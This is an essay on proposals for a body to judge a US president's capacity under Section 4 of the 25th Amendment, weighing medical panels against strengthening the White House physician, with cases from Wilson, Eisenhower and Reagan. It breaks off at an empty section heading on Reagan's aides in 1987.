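# Proposals for an independent body to judge a leader's capacity

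## Section 4 of the 25th Amendment and the body Congress never created

The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, governs what happens when a president dies, resigns or can no longer do the job. Section 4 allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to transfer the president's powers to the vice president when the president cannot or will not step aside. It also permits Congress to create a different body to take the cabinet's place, but Congress has never done so. Most proposals for an outside judgment of a leader's capacity start from that unused provision.

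The question of who should judge a president's capacity came up at the Constitutional Convention. On 27 August 1787 the delegates were debating who should take over from a president who died or became disabled, and John Dickinson of Delaware thought the draft clause too vague. "What is the extent of the term 'disability'," he asked, "and who is to be the judge of it?" James Madison's notes, in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, contain no reply. The delegates postponed the clause. The wording they eventually adopted passed a president's powers to the vice president in case of "Inability", but didn't define the word or set out a procedure for declaring it.

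That gap stayed open for 178 years, and it mattered a great deal at least twice. After a gunman shot James Garfield in July 1881, the president lived for eleven weeks and signed one official paper. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, his cabinet unanimously wanted Vice President Chester Arthur to take over the duties, but split on whether Garfield could have them back if he recovered, and took no action. In October 1919 a stroke paralysed Woodrow Wilson's left side. When cabinet members discussed whether Vice President Thomas Marshall might step in, Wilson's physician and private secretary stopped them. Wilson later demanded the resignation of the secretary of state, who had been calling the cabinet together.

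The killing of John F. Kennedy in November 1963 made the subject urgent, because people asked what would have happened had he survived in a coma. It "produced a flurry of additional proposals", according to John Feerick, a law professor who helped draft the amendment, quoted in PBS's *Could the 25th Amendment be invoked against Trump*. Birch Bayh, the Indiana senator who led the effort, and his colleagues passed over earlier ideas for a standing commission and gave the first decision to the vice president and cabinet. The Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that these people stood closest to the president "both politically and physically" and could act fast. It assumed that they would consult medical experts first, though the amendment does not require it. Some members of Congress objected to allowing any alternative to the cabinet, while supporters defended it as flexibility for the future.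 Congress approved the final text in the summer of 1965.

### How a transfer of power works

Section 3 of the amendment lets a president hand over power voluntarily and take it back by letter. Presidents have used it for a few hours at a time while under anaesthesia, most recently Joe Biden in 2021. Nobody has ever invoked Section 4, which covers the harder case of a president who does not hand over power voluntarily.

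To invoke Section 4, the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments must declare in writing that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". There are 15 department heads, so eight must agree. In Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), members of a Yale Law School clinic put the total at nine officials, counting the vice president. Others who attend cabinet meetings by custom, such as the ambassador to the United Nations, have no vote. Whether acting department heads can vote is less certain. A 1965 House committee report counted them, but some senators at the time had doubts.

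The declaration goes to the Speaker of the House and to the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is away. The vice president then becomes acting president, without a hearing or a vote in Congress. The president keeps the office and the title but loses the powers. The exact moment of the transfer is disputed. The Yale clinic holds that it happens when the officials send the declaration, whereas the Congressional Research Service reads the text as suggesting that the two congressional officers must first receive it.

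The president can answer at any time with a letter stating that no inability exists. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they don't, the president takes the powers back. If they do, the vice president stays on as acting president and the dispute goes to Congress, which must assemble within 48 hours if it is not already in session.

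Congress then has 21 days to decide. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house find that the president is unable to serve. If either house falls short, or the 21 days pass without a vote, the president resumes power. With four days for the reply and two for Congress to assemble, a dispute can last at most 27 days from the president's letter. A president who loses the vote can later declare again that the inability has ended, any number of times, and each declaration can restart the process.

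### The votes in Congress

If every seat is filled and every member votes, two-thirds is 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to return the president to power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) explains that the two-thirds is of members present and voting, so the threshold falls when fewer members vote. If only 400 representatives voted, 267 votes would meet it.

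The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, 218 votes if every member takes part, but it needs 72 more to uphold a contested finding of inability under Section 4. Both procedures require two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes. An impeached president stays in power until the Senate convicts, and conviction removes the president permanently. Under Section 4, the president loses power immediately, before Congress considers the matter, and may regain it within weeks. Impeachment also requires an accusation of serious wrongdoing, so it is a poor fit for a president who is merely ill.

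The high threshold and the choice of who can start the process both protect a president against opportunists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5*, the drafters wanted officials who could observe the president's condition and would presumably be loyal. Much of the case for a new body rests on the worry that this loyalty could also keep officials from acknowledging a real inability. Department heads owe their jobs to the president, and a commission at the University of Virginia's Miller Center warned in 1988 that they would probably be too reluctant to admit publicly that anything was wrong.

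### What the "other body" clause leaves open

Section 4 allows the vice president to act with a majority of "such other body as Congress may by law provide" instead of a majority of the department heads. The amendment contains no further instructions about the body.

The clause doesn't limit who may serve on the body. During the debates, members of Congress suggested that Congress might appoint itself, enlarge or shrink the cabinet, or combine legislators with distinguished public figures. Later writers have proposed including Supreme Court justices, physicians and the Surgeon General. The clause also doesn't specify who would choose the members or how long they would serve. Congress could make the body permanent, require each new administration to renew it, or create it for a single illness. Creating it for a single illness would be rushed if a dispute had already reached Congress, since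 Congress would have to pass the law within the same 21 days it had to decide the dispute.

Section 4 also leaves open whether the body must examine the president in person, what happens if the president refuses, and whether the body can begin an inquiry itself or must wait for a request. Senator Jacob Javits of New York told his colleagues in 1965 that Congress could settle such matters by statute. He thought Congress could also make the new body's authority exclusive, so that the cabinet would no longer have a role. If the law left exclusivity unclear, the vice president could take the question in a crisis to whichever group seemed more likely to agree.

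Under Section 4, Congress can give the cabinet's role to a new body but cannot remove the vice president's. Even a unanimous finding by experts would transfer no power unless the vice president joined in it, which is why the Congressional Research Service calls the vice president the "indispensable actor." A reluctant vice president could block any commission, just as he or she can block the cabinet today.

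The other is the phrase "by law", which means Congress must pass an ordinary statute that the president can veto. A concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president, would not be enough. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which with full attendance is again 290 and 67 votes. A Congress with the votes to create the body over a president's objection would already have the votes to sustain a finding of inability against that president. But it still could not act until the vice president and either the cabinet or the new body had declared the president unable to serve.

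A president has little reason to sign such a law, and even less when their health is in question. The Yale clinic, writing in Just Security, judges that past proposals have gained little traction and that one introduced during active discussion of Section 4 would probably need a veto override. So the default remains in force. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) explained that in November 2026 a transfer of Donald Trump's powers would still have depended on Vice President JD Vance and a majority of the cabinet.

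### Impairment and inability

Congress would also have to decide what the new body should look for. The amendment answers Dickinson's second question, about who judges. Gustafson (2009) points out in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* that his first, about what counts as inability, has never had an authoritative answer. The drafters left the term undefined on purpose, and no list could have covered every physical or mental condition that might leave a president unable to serve.

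An impairment is a loss of bodily or mental function that a physician can assess, while inability, in the Constitution, means being unable to discharge the powers and duties of the office. The Working Group on Presidential Disability treated impairment as a medical judgment and inability as a political one. The group, made up of about fifty physicians, lawyers, officials and scholars, first met in 1995 and reported in 1996.

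A stroke can damage a president's speech but spare their judgment. A neurologist can measure the impairment, find its cause and estimate the chances of recovery, but whether the president is unable to serve depends on what the job requires and what the president can still do. A president who can follow a briefing, weigh advice and give clear written orders is arguably still discharging the duties of the office, even if they can't hold press conferences. If the stroke also took away writing and every other way to communicate a decision, the president would be unable to serve, even with sound judgment.

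Bayh's 1965 remarks to the Senate fit this example well. He took inability to mean an impairment that leaves a president unable "to make or communicate" decisions about his own competency to serve. The impairment need not last long, and in another of his illustrations a president lies unconscious for half an hour while missiles fly toward the country. Representative Richard Poff, another drafter, described two likely cases: a president who is unconscious or paralysed and cannot communicate, and one whose mental debility prevents any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside.

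These were remarks in debate, however, and later readers have drawn the boundary in different places. Gustafson stays close to Bayh and would limit Section 4 to a president too impaired to make or communicate a rational decision to step down. The Yale clinic goes further and would let officials infer inability from a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions or repeated incoherence, without a formal diagnosis, provided they consulted medical experts who knew the president's condition. It would still consider a president who is tired, slower than before or below peak capacity able to serve, and it rules out policy disagreement as a ground. A president in the early stages of dementia who is still lucid on most days could easily be considered able to serve under Gustafson's test but not under the clinic's. Courts are unlikely to settle the matter, since Gustafson expects judges to treat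 it as a political question outside their authority.

### Four positions

Reformers and their critics fall into roughly four camps. Herbert Abrams, a radiologist at Stanford, and Bert Park, a neurosurgeon from Missouri, each proposed a medical panel that would examine the president and report its findings, leaving the decision to the officials named in the amendment. The Working Group preferred to strengthen the position of the president's own physician. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, wants Congress to use the "other body" clause to create a commission that could declare a president unable to serve if the vice president agreed. His most recent proposal is the bill published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026). The political scientist Robert Gilbert opposes any new body, arguing in *The Twenty-Fifth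 Amendment and the Establishment of Medical Impairment Panels* (2017) that a standing panel of doctors would make private medical facts public and weaken a president's ability to lead.

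## The case for a medical panel that advises and does not decide

Jimmy Carter was the best-known advocate of a medical panel. In 1994, he proposed in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that an independent body evaluate a president's health when disability came into question. The proposal "never went anywhere", according to Hot Air's *Here's a way for the candidates to get rid of those ridiculous health conspiracy theories* (2016), but it gave a former president's backing to an idea that Park and a few other physicians were already advocating.

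In January 1995, at the Carter Center in Atlanta, Carter told the Working Group, which had formed at his behest (Joynt, 2002, *Who Would Be President?*), that he seriously doubted a White House physician would report a stroke or a change in mental status without the president's full consent. His doubt came from his closeness to his own White House physician, Admiral William Lukash, who had also been his tennis partner, cross-country skiing companion and fellow fly fisherman. He expected no more of a president's wife or staff. *Can the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Deal with a Disabled President?* (Abrams, 1999) recounts these remarks. If Ronald Reagan had developed Alzheimer's disease in office, Carter thought, the people around him would have been strongly inclined to conceal it. Twelve weeks before Carter spoke, Reagan's doctors had announced that he was entering the early stages of the disease.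 In the same statement, held by the Reagan Library (1994), they cited doctor-patient privilege and declined to comment further.

Lukash's own record supports Carter's view. In January 1976 Gerald Ford became the first sitting president to release all the details of a routine physical examination, and Lukash, then Ford's doctor, objected. A White House file at the Reagan Library cites a press report that he feared harm to the confidential relationship and a "bad precedent". Lukash was being stricter than his profession required, because Ford had consented and the American Medical Association objected only to doctors who discussed a public figure's health with the press without the patient's consent. But if a president refused consent, even that rule would keep an ethical doctor as quiet as one who was silent out of loyalty.

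The amendment's drafters did little to fill this gap. Neither house called a physician to testify. Representative Durward Hall, a doctor himself, complained about this on the House floor in April 1965, and colleagues assured him that the cabinet would seek the best medical opinion. The historian James MacGregor Burns had testified to the Senate a year earlier that without clear medical advice, the cabinet could not be sure of the facts and officials might turn to whichever physician was most expedient. He wanted a panel of physicians to report the medical facts. Some twenty years later, Birch Bayh conceded that leaving out medical witnesses "might have been in error".

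### Why the president's own physician may stay silent

Abrams describes other pressures besides friendship. A president can dismiss the White House physician at will, as Bill Clinton dismissed Burton Lee, who had served George H. W. Bush. The post brings prestige and privileges that end with the appointment. Most of the physicians since William McKinley's time have also held military rank, so an instruction to keep a diagnosis secret would come from their commander-in-chief. Doctors also owe their first duty to the patient. If a president believes secrecy is good for him, or if disclosure might worsen his condition, a conscientious doctor has a professional reason to say nothing.

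Woodrow Wilson's physician, Cary Grayson, was apparently ready to disclose Wilson's stroke in October 1919, but Wilson's wife stopped him. The next spring, Wilson himself twice raised the possibility of resigning, and Grayson encouraged him to believe he could carry on.

No single doctor, also, can be expert in everything that might disable a president. Franklin Roosevelt's physician was an ear, nose and throat specialist, and Wilson's had trained as a gynaecologist. Several of Reagan's doctors tested his mental state with standard questions, such as asking him to count down from 100 by sevens. But T. Burton Smith, the urologist who ran the White House medical office from January 1985 to January 1987, when Reagan was in his mid-seventies, later said that he had at times been less thorough in examining neurological function.

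Gilbert considers this distrust badly out of date. He points out that Daniel Ruge, Reagan's physician in 1981, was convinced that Reagan should invoke the 25th Amendment after being shot. John Hutton, a later Reagan physician, thought it absurd for the president to take back his powers nine hours after cancer surgery in 1985. Gilbert is right that neither man acted as Grayson did. But Reagan's political aides decided against invoking the amendment in 1981, and in 1985 Reagan resumed his powers anyway. These cases are evidence that doctors have improved, but also that a White House can disregard a good doctor without the public finding out.

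Concealment continued after the amendment took effect. Rosenthal, in *The Oval Office Needs a Clinical Ethics Consultation*, writes that physicians concealed how severe Donald Trump's COVID infection was. Abrams has the stronger argument in this exchange, because it holds even if most White House physicians are honest, as long as outsiders cannot tell a candid physician from a compliant one.

### Six physicians and a yearly examination

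Abrams proposed a panel of doctors who would examine the president but never treat him. He first described it in 1995 and gave the fullest version in 1999. Its six members would be two internists, two neurologists, a psychiatrist and a surgeon. Half would specialise in the brain or the mind because Abrams thought a president's ability to make rational decisions mattered most. The panel could call in other specialists when needed.

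The appointments would go through several hands:

1. The president of the Institute of Medicine, a body of eminent physicians and scientists since renamed the National Academy of Medicine, would recommend two candidates for each seat, on the advice of its governing council.
2. The surgeon general would choose one of the two.
3. The secretary of health and human services would approve the panel's composition, which would have to include "a reasonable mix of Democrats and Republicans".

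Members would serve six-year terms. The first six would draw lots for terms of one to six years, so that one seat would fall vacant each year and five experienced members would always remain. The president could not dismiss any of them.

Security of tenure is the strongest part of this design. The method of appointment is weaker, because the president nominates the surgeon general and the health secretary, who would fill four of the six seats over a four-year term. The Institute's shortlist limits the president's influence, since these officials could choose only between two people whom other physicians had already vetted. Abrams's plan still compares well with one that the historian Robert Dallek proposed in a lecture broadcast as WBUR's *Presidential Disability* (2001). Dallek suggested an independent medical office whose members the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, and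 who would leave when the president did. Senate confirmation would give them more public standing than Abrams's doctors, but they would all owe their posts to the president whose health they were assessing.

Once a year the panel's members would join the president's physician at a military hospital to go over the president's medical history, examine him and review laboratory results. They would then summarise the significant findings for the president, the vice president and the public. The yearly visit would also give them a baseline. A neurologist who has examined the same person every year is more likely to notice a subtle decline than one who first meets a 78-year-old in a crisis.

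The panel's second job would begin when the president's physician or the vice president notified it of a possible disability. It would convene at once, examine the president and report its findings to the president and vice president. Significant findings would again go to the public afterwards. The vice president and cabinet would then decide, as they do now, whether the impairment amounted to inability, and they could disregard the doctors.

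Abrams called the president's physician "the weakest link in this chain", because a physician who wanted to protect the president could choose not to summon the panel. He answered that the next yearly examination would expose any chronic illness, so hiding one would be worse for the physician than reporting it. This works for a slow dementia, but much less well for a stroke a month after the examination, which a physician might hide for most of a year, as Wilson's circle did. The vice president could still summon the panel, but only if he or she knew that something was wrong.

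The panel cannot convene itself, which answers another worry. In 1958 Attorney General William Rogers warned that formal machinery for examining presidents would give "a hostile commission power to harass the president constantly". A panel that meets once a year, and otherwise only when the president's doctor or vice president asks, has little opportunity to harass anyone. Congress could let the members start their own inquiries, so that the panel no longer relied on the doctor or vice president to call it, but Rogers's objection would then be much stronger.

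The best argument for the plan is that it could make the vice president and cabinet more willing to use Section 4. Abrams worried that loyalty would hold back the cabinet, and that vice presidents hesitate for fear of looking hungry for power. He thought an independent report would make it easier for both to act and harder to justify doing nothing. It might also make Section 4 unnecessary, because a president who expected the panel to report an illness would have a reason to announce it first and step aside temporarily under Section 3.

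Because the panel would have no vote, it would also need less legal authority than a commission. Abrams thought Congress could create it through a statute that named the same department heads as the "other body" and required them to consult the panel. The cabinet would keep its role, but the president could veto the bill. A concurrent resolution would avoid a veto but, as Abrams conceded, would lack the full force of a statute. He was content to rely on political pressure, because every future candidate would run knowing that the panel existed, and a president who refused to be examined would invite accusations of a cover-up.

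### How Park's plan differed

Park eventually proposed a similar design. His 1988 article, *Presidential Disability*, counted at least four occasions in the previous hundred years when a president's illness had paralysed the executive. At first he wanted Congress to use the "other body" clause to create what he called a Presidential Disability Commission. Feerick pointed out that the commission would then replace the cabinet, and its members would have to join the vice president in declaring the president unable to serve.

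Giving the commission half of the deciding vote under Section 4 conflicted with the role Park wanted for it. In his 1993 book *Ailing, Aging, Addicted*, he wrote that it would have no power to start proceedings against a president, "much less to depose him", and would only gather medical facts for the vice president. By 1995 Park had recast the commission as an adviser and left the decision with the vice president and cabinet. In December 1996 he asked the Working Group to suggest wording for a concurrent resolution that would set out the panel's membership and how to select it, but the group voted against the idea.

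Park's revised plan had much in common with Abrams's, including the yearly examination. But only some of its members had to be physicians, and those would be skilled in rating disability, which Park proposed to express as a percentage. The parties would have equal numbers of members, whereas Abrams called for a "reasonable mix" without defining it. Gilbert, who opposes both plans, thinks the equal division is clearly better. Members would be chosen before a new administration began, so that nobody could pick them with a particular illness in mind.

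The most important difference is that Park's commission would report its results to the vice president, while Abrams wanted the public to hear them as well. Several of the objections to medical panels are weaker if the panel does not publish its results.

### "Committee medicine" and delay

Physicians who had worked in the White House were among the plan's sharper critics. Lee, the doctor whom Clinton dismissed, argued that "committee medicine" always yields "the lowest common denominator of medical decision making" and ignores how expert clinicians work. Bayh had his own doubts about the president's physician, but he also thought it impossible to diagnose by committee.

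Abrams answered that doctors do it every day. Hospitals convene tumour boards and cardiac conferences, where specialists discuss a difficult case and nearly always agree on a diagnosis and a treatment. The panel would leave the president's everyday care to the White House physician and give an opinion only on how impaired the president was. Lee's criticism would be a good one if the six doctors also managed that care. Abrams is persuasive on this point, but the doctors might still disagree, and a divided report on a president would be a political problem that tumour boards never face.

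Critics also doubted that six specialists from around the country could assemble in time. Abrams conceded that they might need a few hours to reach Washington. In the meantime, the vice president and cabinet would rely on the president's physician and local consultants. He suggested that the panel plan in advance for every likely kind of illness and, if possible, examine the president in a secure suite at George Washington University Hospital, a few minutes from the White House.

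Abrams's plan would not oblige the vice president and cabinet to wait for a panel if a president collapsed during a military crisis, when a few hours could matter enormously. They would not need one to establish that an unconscious president can't give orders. The harder cases develop over months, or begin when a president announces a recovery that others doubt. Doctors who already know the patient could use the four days allowed for contesting such a claim better than newly recruited ones, who would spend part of that time reading the medical history.

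The same point weakens the claim that a panel is unnecessary because the White House can always summon consultants. Connie Mariano, Clinton's physician, told the Working Group that she could call on specialists from the naval hospital at Bethesda and from two Washington universities. These consultants might be as skilled as the panel's members, but they would have no baseline, and the public would know that the president's own doctor had picked them. Lee thought the press would uncover any serious illness anyway. Reporters may well learn that a president is in hospital, but they can't measure a gradual loss of judgment.

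### Confidentiality and leaks

Patients tell doctors the truth partly because they expect doctors to keep it private. A president who feared that candour might end his presidency might hide symptoms or avoid treatment, so a panel meant to reveal illness could make it harder to detect. Gilbert adds that a president has privacy rights like anyone else, and finds it troubling that the law might force him to let strangers examine him, some of whom his opponents might have helped to choose.

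Abrams replied first that the panel's members would not be the president's doctors. They would examine him on behalf of others, with his knowledge, and he would remain free to confide in his own physician. Insurers and employers routinely use doctors this way. The separation would also protect the White House physician, who could keep treating the president without having to inform on him.

His second reply was that confidentiality has never been absolute. The law requires doctors to report gunshot wounds, communicable diseases, suspected child abuse and conditions that make a driver unsafe. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to break confidence to protect someone a patient intends to harm. Airline pilots undergo regular screening for heart disease and can lose their jobs over an abnormal result.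 The Joint Chiefs of Staff have yearly physical examinations, and Abrams saw no reason to exempt their commander-in-chief.

These comparisons justify a confidential report to the vice president, but they do less to justify publishing the results every year, which Abrams also wanted. An abnormal electrocardiogram goes to the pilot's employer, who can ground the pilot, and the passengers never see it. A therapist who follows *Tarasoff* takes steps to protect the person in danger but does not publish the patient's file. Abrams could answer that the public is the president's employer, and expectations have moved in his direction. Kao (2000), in *Health and Mental Competency of Presidents*, observed that privacy had yielded over time to the public's right to know. Annas (1995), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wanted to curb the press's demand for candidates' medical records but still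 accepted that presidents will have to disclose actual illnesses and injuries in office. But disclosing actual illnesses and injuries reveals less than publishing everything significant that six specialists might find in a yearly examination, so the change in expectations does not quite justify Abrams's proposal.

He also dismissed the risk of leaks too quickly. White House leaks are so common, he wrote, that the panel would be no likelier a source than any of the hundreds of employees who talk to reporters. The panel may not leak more often than they do, but a leaked finding by six eminent physicians would be harder to deny than a rumour from an aide. This hardly matters for Abrams's own plan, because the significant findings would become public anyway. It is a more serious problem for Park's, which depends on the vice president receiving the findings in confidence.

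### Whether published findings would weaken a president

Beyond privacy, Gilbert's main objection is that a panel that announced a president's ailments would reduce his influence, even if he were still perfectly able to do the job. Gilbert draws on the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who argued that a president's formal powers, such as the veto, matter less than the ability to persuade. Legislators, officials, governors, journalists and foreign governments watch a president constantly and decide how far to cooperate partly by judging his skill and will. Gilbert argues that they would judge him less favorably if they learned of his ailments.

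Dwight Eisenhower is his best example. In 1955 a cardiologist, Thomas Mattingly, found an aneurysm, a weakened and bulging area, in the president's heart. If doctors had announced it, Eisenhower might not have run again in 1956, or might have lost. He won, completed his second term and lived until 1969, and the autopsy confirmed that the aneurysm had never ruptured. A surgeon also privately told Eisenhower's circle that a man of his age had only one chance in seven or nine of recovering from the intestinal operation he underwent in 1956, but Eisenhower recovered. Publishing either opinion would have alarmed the public and misled it about a president who was still able to serve.

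The same history also contains evidence against Gilbert. Before the 1956 election, the public knew about Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955 and his operation in 1956. The day before the vote, his opponent, Adlai Stevenson, said on television that the scientific evidence pointed to Eisenhower's death in office and a Nixon presidency. Voters still re-elected Eisenhower. Disclosing a serious illness evidently need not destroy a president's standing, at least when he is popular and visibly recovering.

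Gilbert also asks what good it would have done to publicise Franklin Roosevelt's ailments during the Second World War. One answer is that voters could have considered them in November 1944, before electing him to a fourth term. He died less than three months into that term. Some loss of influence is also appropriate when an impairment is real, because legislators and allies who discount a failing president's promises are responding to accurate information.

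Gilbert relies on Neustadt's theory, but Neustadt's own position only partly supports Gilbert's argument. Neustadt opposed a medical panel, though in January 1995 he told the Working Group that he could see no better vehicle than the president's physician "to convey to the nation an unbiased view of his health". He thus expected someone to inform the nation, but disagreed with Abrams about who should do it.

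Gilbert's argument is strong against the yearly bulletin, because most findings in a person of presidential age don't affect the ability to serve, and opponents would exploit them anyway. It is much weaker against telling the public that a president has a serious impairment, and it barely applies to a private report to the vice president. Congress could therefore keep the yearly results confidential and require publication only when the panel found an impairment serious enough to raise the question of inability.

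That would weaken the pressure to act. Abrams counted on publicity to make inaction politically difficult, and a vice president who received a worrying but inconclusive report in private could ignore it. The change would also give the panel's rare public announcements more influence. Under Abrams's wording, the doctors would report whether there was an impairment "requiring consideration of invocation" of the amendment. Publicly reporting such an impairment would come close to recommending invocation, and Gilbert objects to physicians making any recommendation. The vice president and cabinet could still legally disagree, but they would have to explain publicly why they had overruled six doctors.

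## The case for strengthening the president's physician

The Working Group on Presidential Disability heard the arguments for a panel of outside doctors but chose to strengthen the role of the president's own physician. James Toole, a neurologist, and Arthur Link, a historian of Woodrow Wilson's presidency, convened the group in 1994, after Carter's appeal, with backing from the Carter Center and the Bowman Gray School of Medicine in North Carolina. According to Bellamy's law review article *Presidential Disability* (2000), Toole and Link wrote in 1994 that officials were unlikely to use Section 4 unless a president was comatose or obviously impaired.

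The members included neurologists, psychiatrists, historians, lawyers, political scientists and journalists, according to Smith in *Presidency*. They met at the Carter Center, then at Wake Forest University, and finally, in 1996, at the White House Center in Washington. Carter and Ford advised them, as did current and former White House physicians. Bayh and Feerick took part, along with Joel Goldstein, a law professor who studies the vice presidency. Mariano was also a member, according to the Clinton Library.

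Late in 1996 the group gave Clinton nine recommendations, which in substance were:

1. The 25th Amendment needs no further constitutional amendment, but officials need guidelines for using it.
2. Officials should consider a transfer of power whenever there is substantial concern about a president's ability to do the job.
3. Every president should have a formal contingency plan in place before inauguration.
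4. Whether a president is impaired is a medical judgment that rests on examination and tests, and relatives and close associates can contribute useful information.
5. Whether a president is unable to serve is a political judgment for the officials whom the Constitution names.
6. The president should appoint a senior physician, civilian or military, to take charge of the president's care, direct the White House medical unit and supply the medical facts when a question arises under the amendment.
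7. The senior physician should consult the best specialists in the relevant fields.
8. The senior physician is the best source of information about the president's health, but the president or the president's representatives are responsible for informing the public accurately.
9. Officials should make the amendment better known and remove the stigma from using it.

Carter and Ford endorsed the recommendations of the Working Group on Disability in US Presidents, according to the publisher of its proceedings. A president could carry out nearly all of them without Congress. The plan therefore avoids the risk of a veto, which any body created by statute would face, but it also leaves a president free to ignore the recommendations.

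### Why the group did not propose a commission

The group had voted down Park's proposal for a panel. Smith calls Congress's power to create another body perhaps the most controversial issue to emerge from the amendment, because political scientists hesitate to let one branch interfere so directly in another. Bayh worried that doctors would disagree in public. A four-to-three vote, he wrote, "would hardly soothe the nerves" of Americans already anxious about the president's health. Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel, saw no need for a panel. He told the group in January 1995 that the vice president and cabinet would get medical advice, and said, "You can rely on the White House physician."

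Abrams answered all three objections. Section 4 already lets Congress replace the cabinet with another body and decide a contested case, so a committee that only supplied information would intrude on the executive much less. A cabinet could also split by a single vote, and nobody considers that a reason to exclude it. He added that if good doctors might disagree about a president, relying on one of them is riskier. He compared the physician's position to that of a Justice Department investigating its own president, whose interests are too close to the president's for outsiders to trust the result.

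His point about disagreement is the most convincing. With only one doctor, the public would hear a single opinion, but the uncertainty would be just as great. The seventh recommendation, on outside specialists, is only a partial remedy, because the senior physician would still choose the specialists and report their findings.

Bayh, Feerick and Goldstein wrote a minority opinion qualifying the group's fourth recommendation. According to Abrams, they held that the amendment's drafters had intended the constitutional decision-makers to "solicit appropriate medical advice", and they worried that an assessment of the president might leak. But Bayh wanted the physician to have a firmer duty to report concerns than the group recommended. In April 1995 he suggested that Congress ensure that the physician promptly told the chief of staff and the vice president of any question about the president's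 ability to perform.

### Rank, duty and a plan agreed in advance

The group would have placed the senior physician in the Executive Office of the President, with responsibility for "facilitating the application of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment". It suggested a title such as assistant or deputy assistant to the president, or an equivalent military rank. Assistant to the president is the highest rank on the White House staff. Gilbert explains that the former White House physicians in the group wanted the senior physician to have enough standing for the rest of the staff to take the physician's advice seriously.

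Suppose a president needs emergency surgery. Under a plan the president approved while well, the physician would already know that a general anaesthetic called for a transfer of power, and would inform the president, the vice president and the White House counsel. If the president was conscious and willing, he would sign a letter under Section 3. If not, the physician would give the medical facts to the vice president and cabinet, who would decide whether to use Section 4. Nobody would have to raise an awkward subject for the first time during an emergency, and aides could not easily call the physician disloyal for following the president's instructions.

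Such plans are older than the amendment. Eisenhower and Nixon wrote down what they would do if Eisenhower became disabled, and Kennedy and Johnson made similar agreements with their vice presidents. A modern plan would have to cover more situations. Bellamy suggests dividing the medical ones into emergencies, scheduled surgery and chronic illness, and refers to Abrams's list of triggers, which includes general anaesthesia, heavy use of psychoactive drugs, a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, inability to communicate and the death of a close relative. A physician can identify most of these with little room for argument. An illness that impairs judgment gradually is still hard to plan for, because there is no single day when the plan should clearly be activated.

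The Miller Center commission of 1988, led by Bayh and Herbert Brownell, Eisenhower's attorney general, had already recommended much of this. Its members also wanted to make the existing amendment work instead of adding a new body. They urged each new president to settle procedures with the vice president, senior staff and physician at the start of the administration, and to treat Section 3 as routine during surgery. They understood that this would not cover every case, and in their report described Section 4 as meant for a president who is "disabled but unwilling to step aside". The Working Group's main addition was to give the physician a higher rank and an explicit duty under the amendment.

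The higher rank would not protect the physician's job, since the president could still dismiss him or her at will. In 2019 Trump made Ronny Jackson, his former White House physician, an assistant to the president and his chief medical adviser. Jackson later won a seat in Congress as a Republican with Trump's endorsement. The title evidently gives a doctor access to the president but no more independence.

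### Reagan's doctors in 1981 and 1985

The Working Group's approach makes most sense if White House doctors tend to reach the right conclusion but lack the influence to act on it. That fairly describes what happened in 1981. After John Hinckley shot Reagan on 30 March, the president spent three hours in surgery and more than five under anaesthesia, and he suffered from exhaustion and pneumonia for days. Ruge owed his post partly to a family connection, since Reagan's father-in-law, a fellow neurosurgeon, had chosen him, but he still came to his own view that the amendment should be invoked.

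White House officials decided against a transfer of power while Ruge was at the hospital with his patient. The attorney general explained the amendment to the cabinet members and staff. Bellamy recounts that one of Reagan's assistants then decided that the "subject was inappropriate", and the others agreed. The staff had no constitutional authority to reject a transfer of power, but Vice President George H. W. Bush deferred to them.

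A higher rank might have given Ruge's opinion more weight, but a plan requiring him to report directly to the vice president would probably have helped more. Bayh's version of this duty was flawed because one of the two people the doctor would have warned was the chief of staff, and in 1981 the president's staff were the obstacle.

Nobody disputes that Reagan was unable to make decisions during the operation, but it is less certain how long he remained unable to serve. Two of his surgeons later wrote that his mind was "unusually clear given his injuries". Abrams, in his book on the shooting, described how surprised hospital staff were to find the president watching cartoons while television covered a crisis in Poland, where Soviet troops were massing near the border. Neither observation settles whether he could have made a serious decision that week.

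In July 1985, Reagan handed over his powers before cancer surgery. He followed the steps in Section 3 but wrote that he was not invoking it, because he did not want to set a precedent that might bind later presidents, according to a 1999 overview by the Congressional Research Service. Some experts think he invoked it anyway. That evening, while still heavily medicated with painkillers, he signed a second letter and took the powers back.

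Hutton's objection to this quick return is weaker evidence that a doctor was overruled than it first appears. Gilbert takes it from an oral history interview that Hutton gave in 2004, nineteen years later, and T. Burton Smith, not Hutton, was the chief White House physician in July 1985. The interview is good evidence of what Hutton believed, but it does not establish that he pressed his objection with anyone who could have stopped Reagan.

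Hutton had a sound medical reason for concern. Smith, the historian, points out that older people can be slow to clear anaesthetic drugs, which is why hospitals send outpatients home with someone to look after them. Signing a letter in a recovery room does not show that a president can weigh a difficult decision. But under Section 3 a president needs nobody's approval to resume power. A plan could set a minimum wait after general anaesthesia, and a senior physician could remind the president of it. If he insisted on returning early, only the vice president and cabinet could stop him, by using Section 4.

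Gilbert connects the early return to the Iran-Contra scandal. Reagan apparently gave final approval to arms sales to Iran while recovering in hospital, and Gilbert thinks he might have avoided the affair by waiting to return. Smith suggests that Reagan may have been truthful when he testified that he could not remember authorising the sales. Both claims are plausible, but the policy's supporters in the administration could have asked him again a week later, so the painkillers are a stronger argument for waiting than the scandal.

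### The aides who considered Section 4 in 1987

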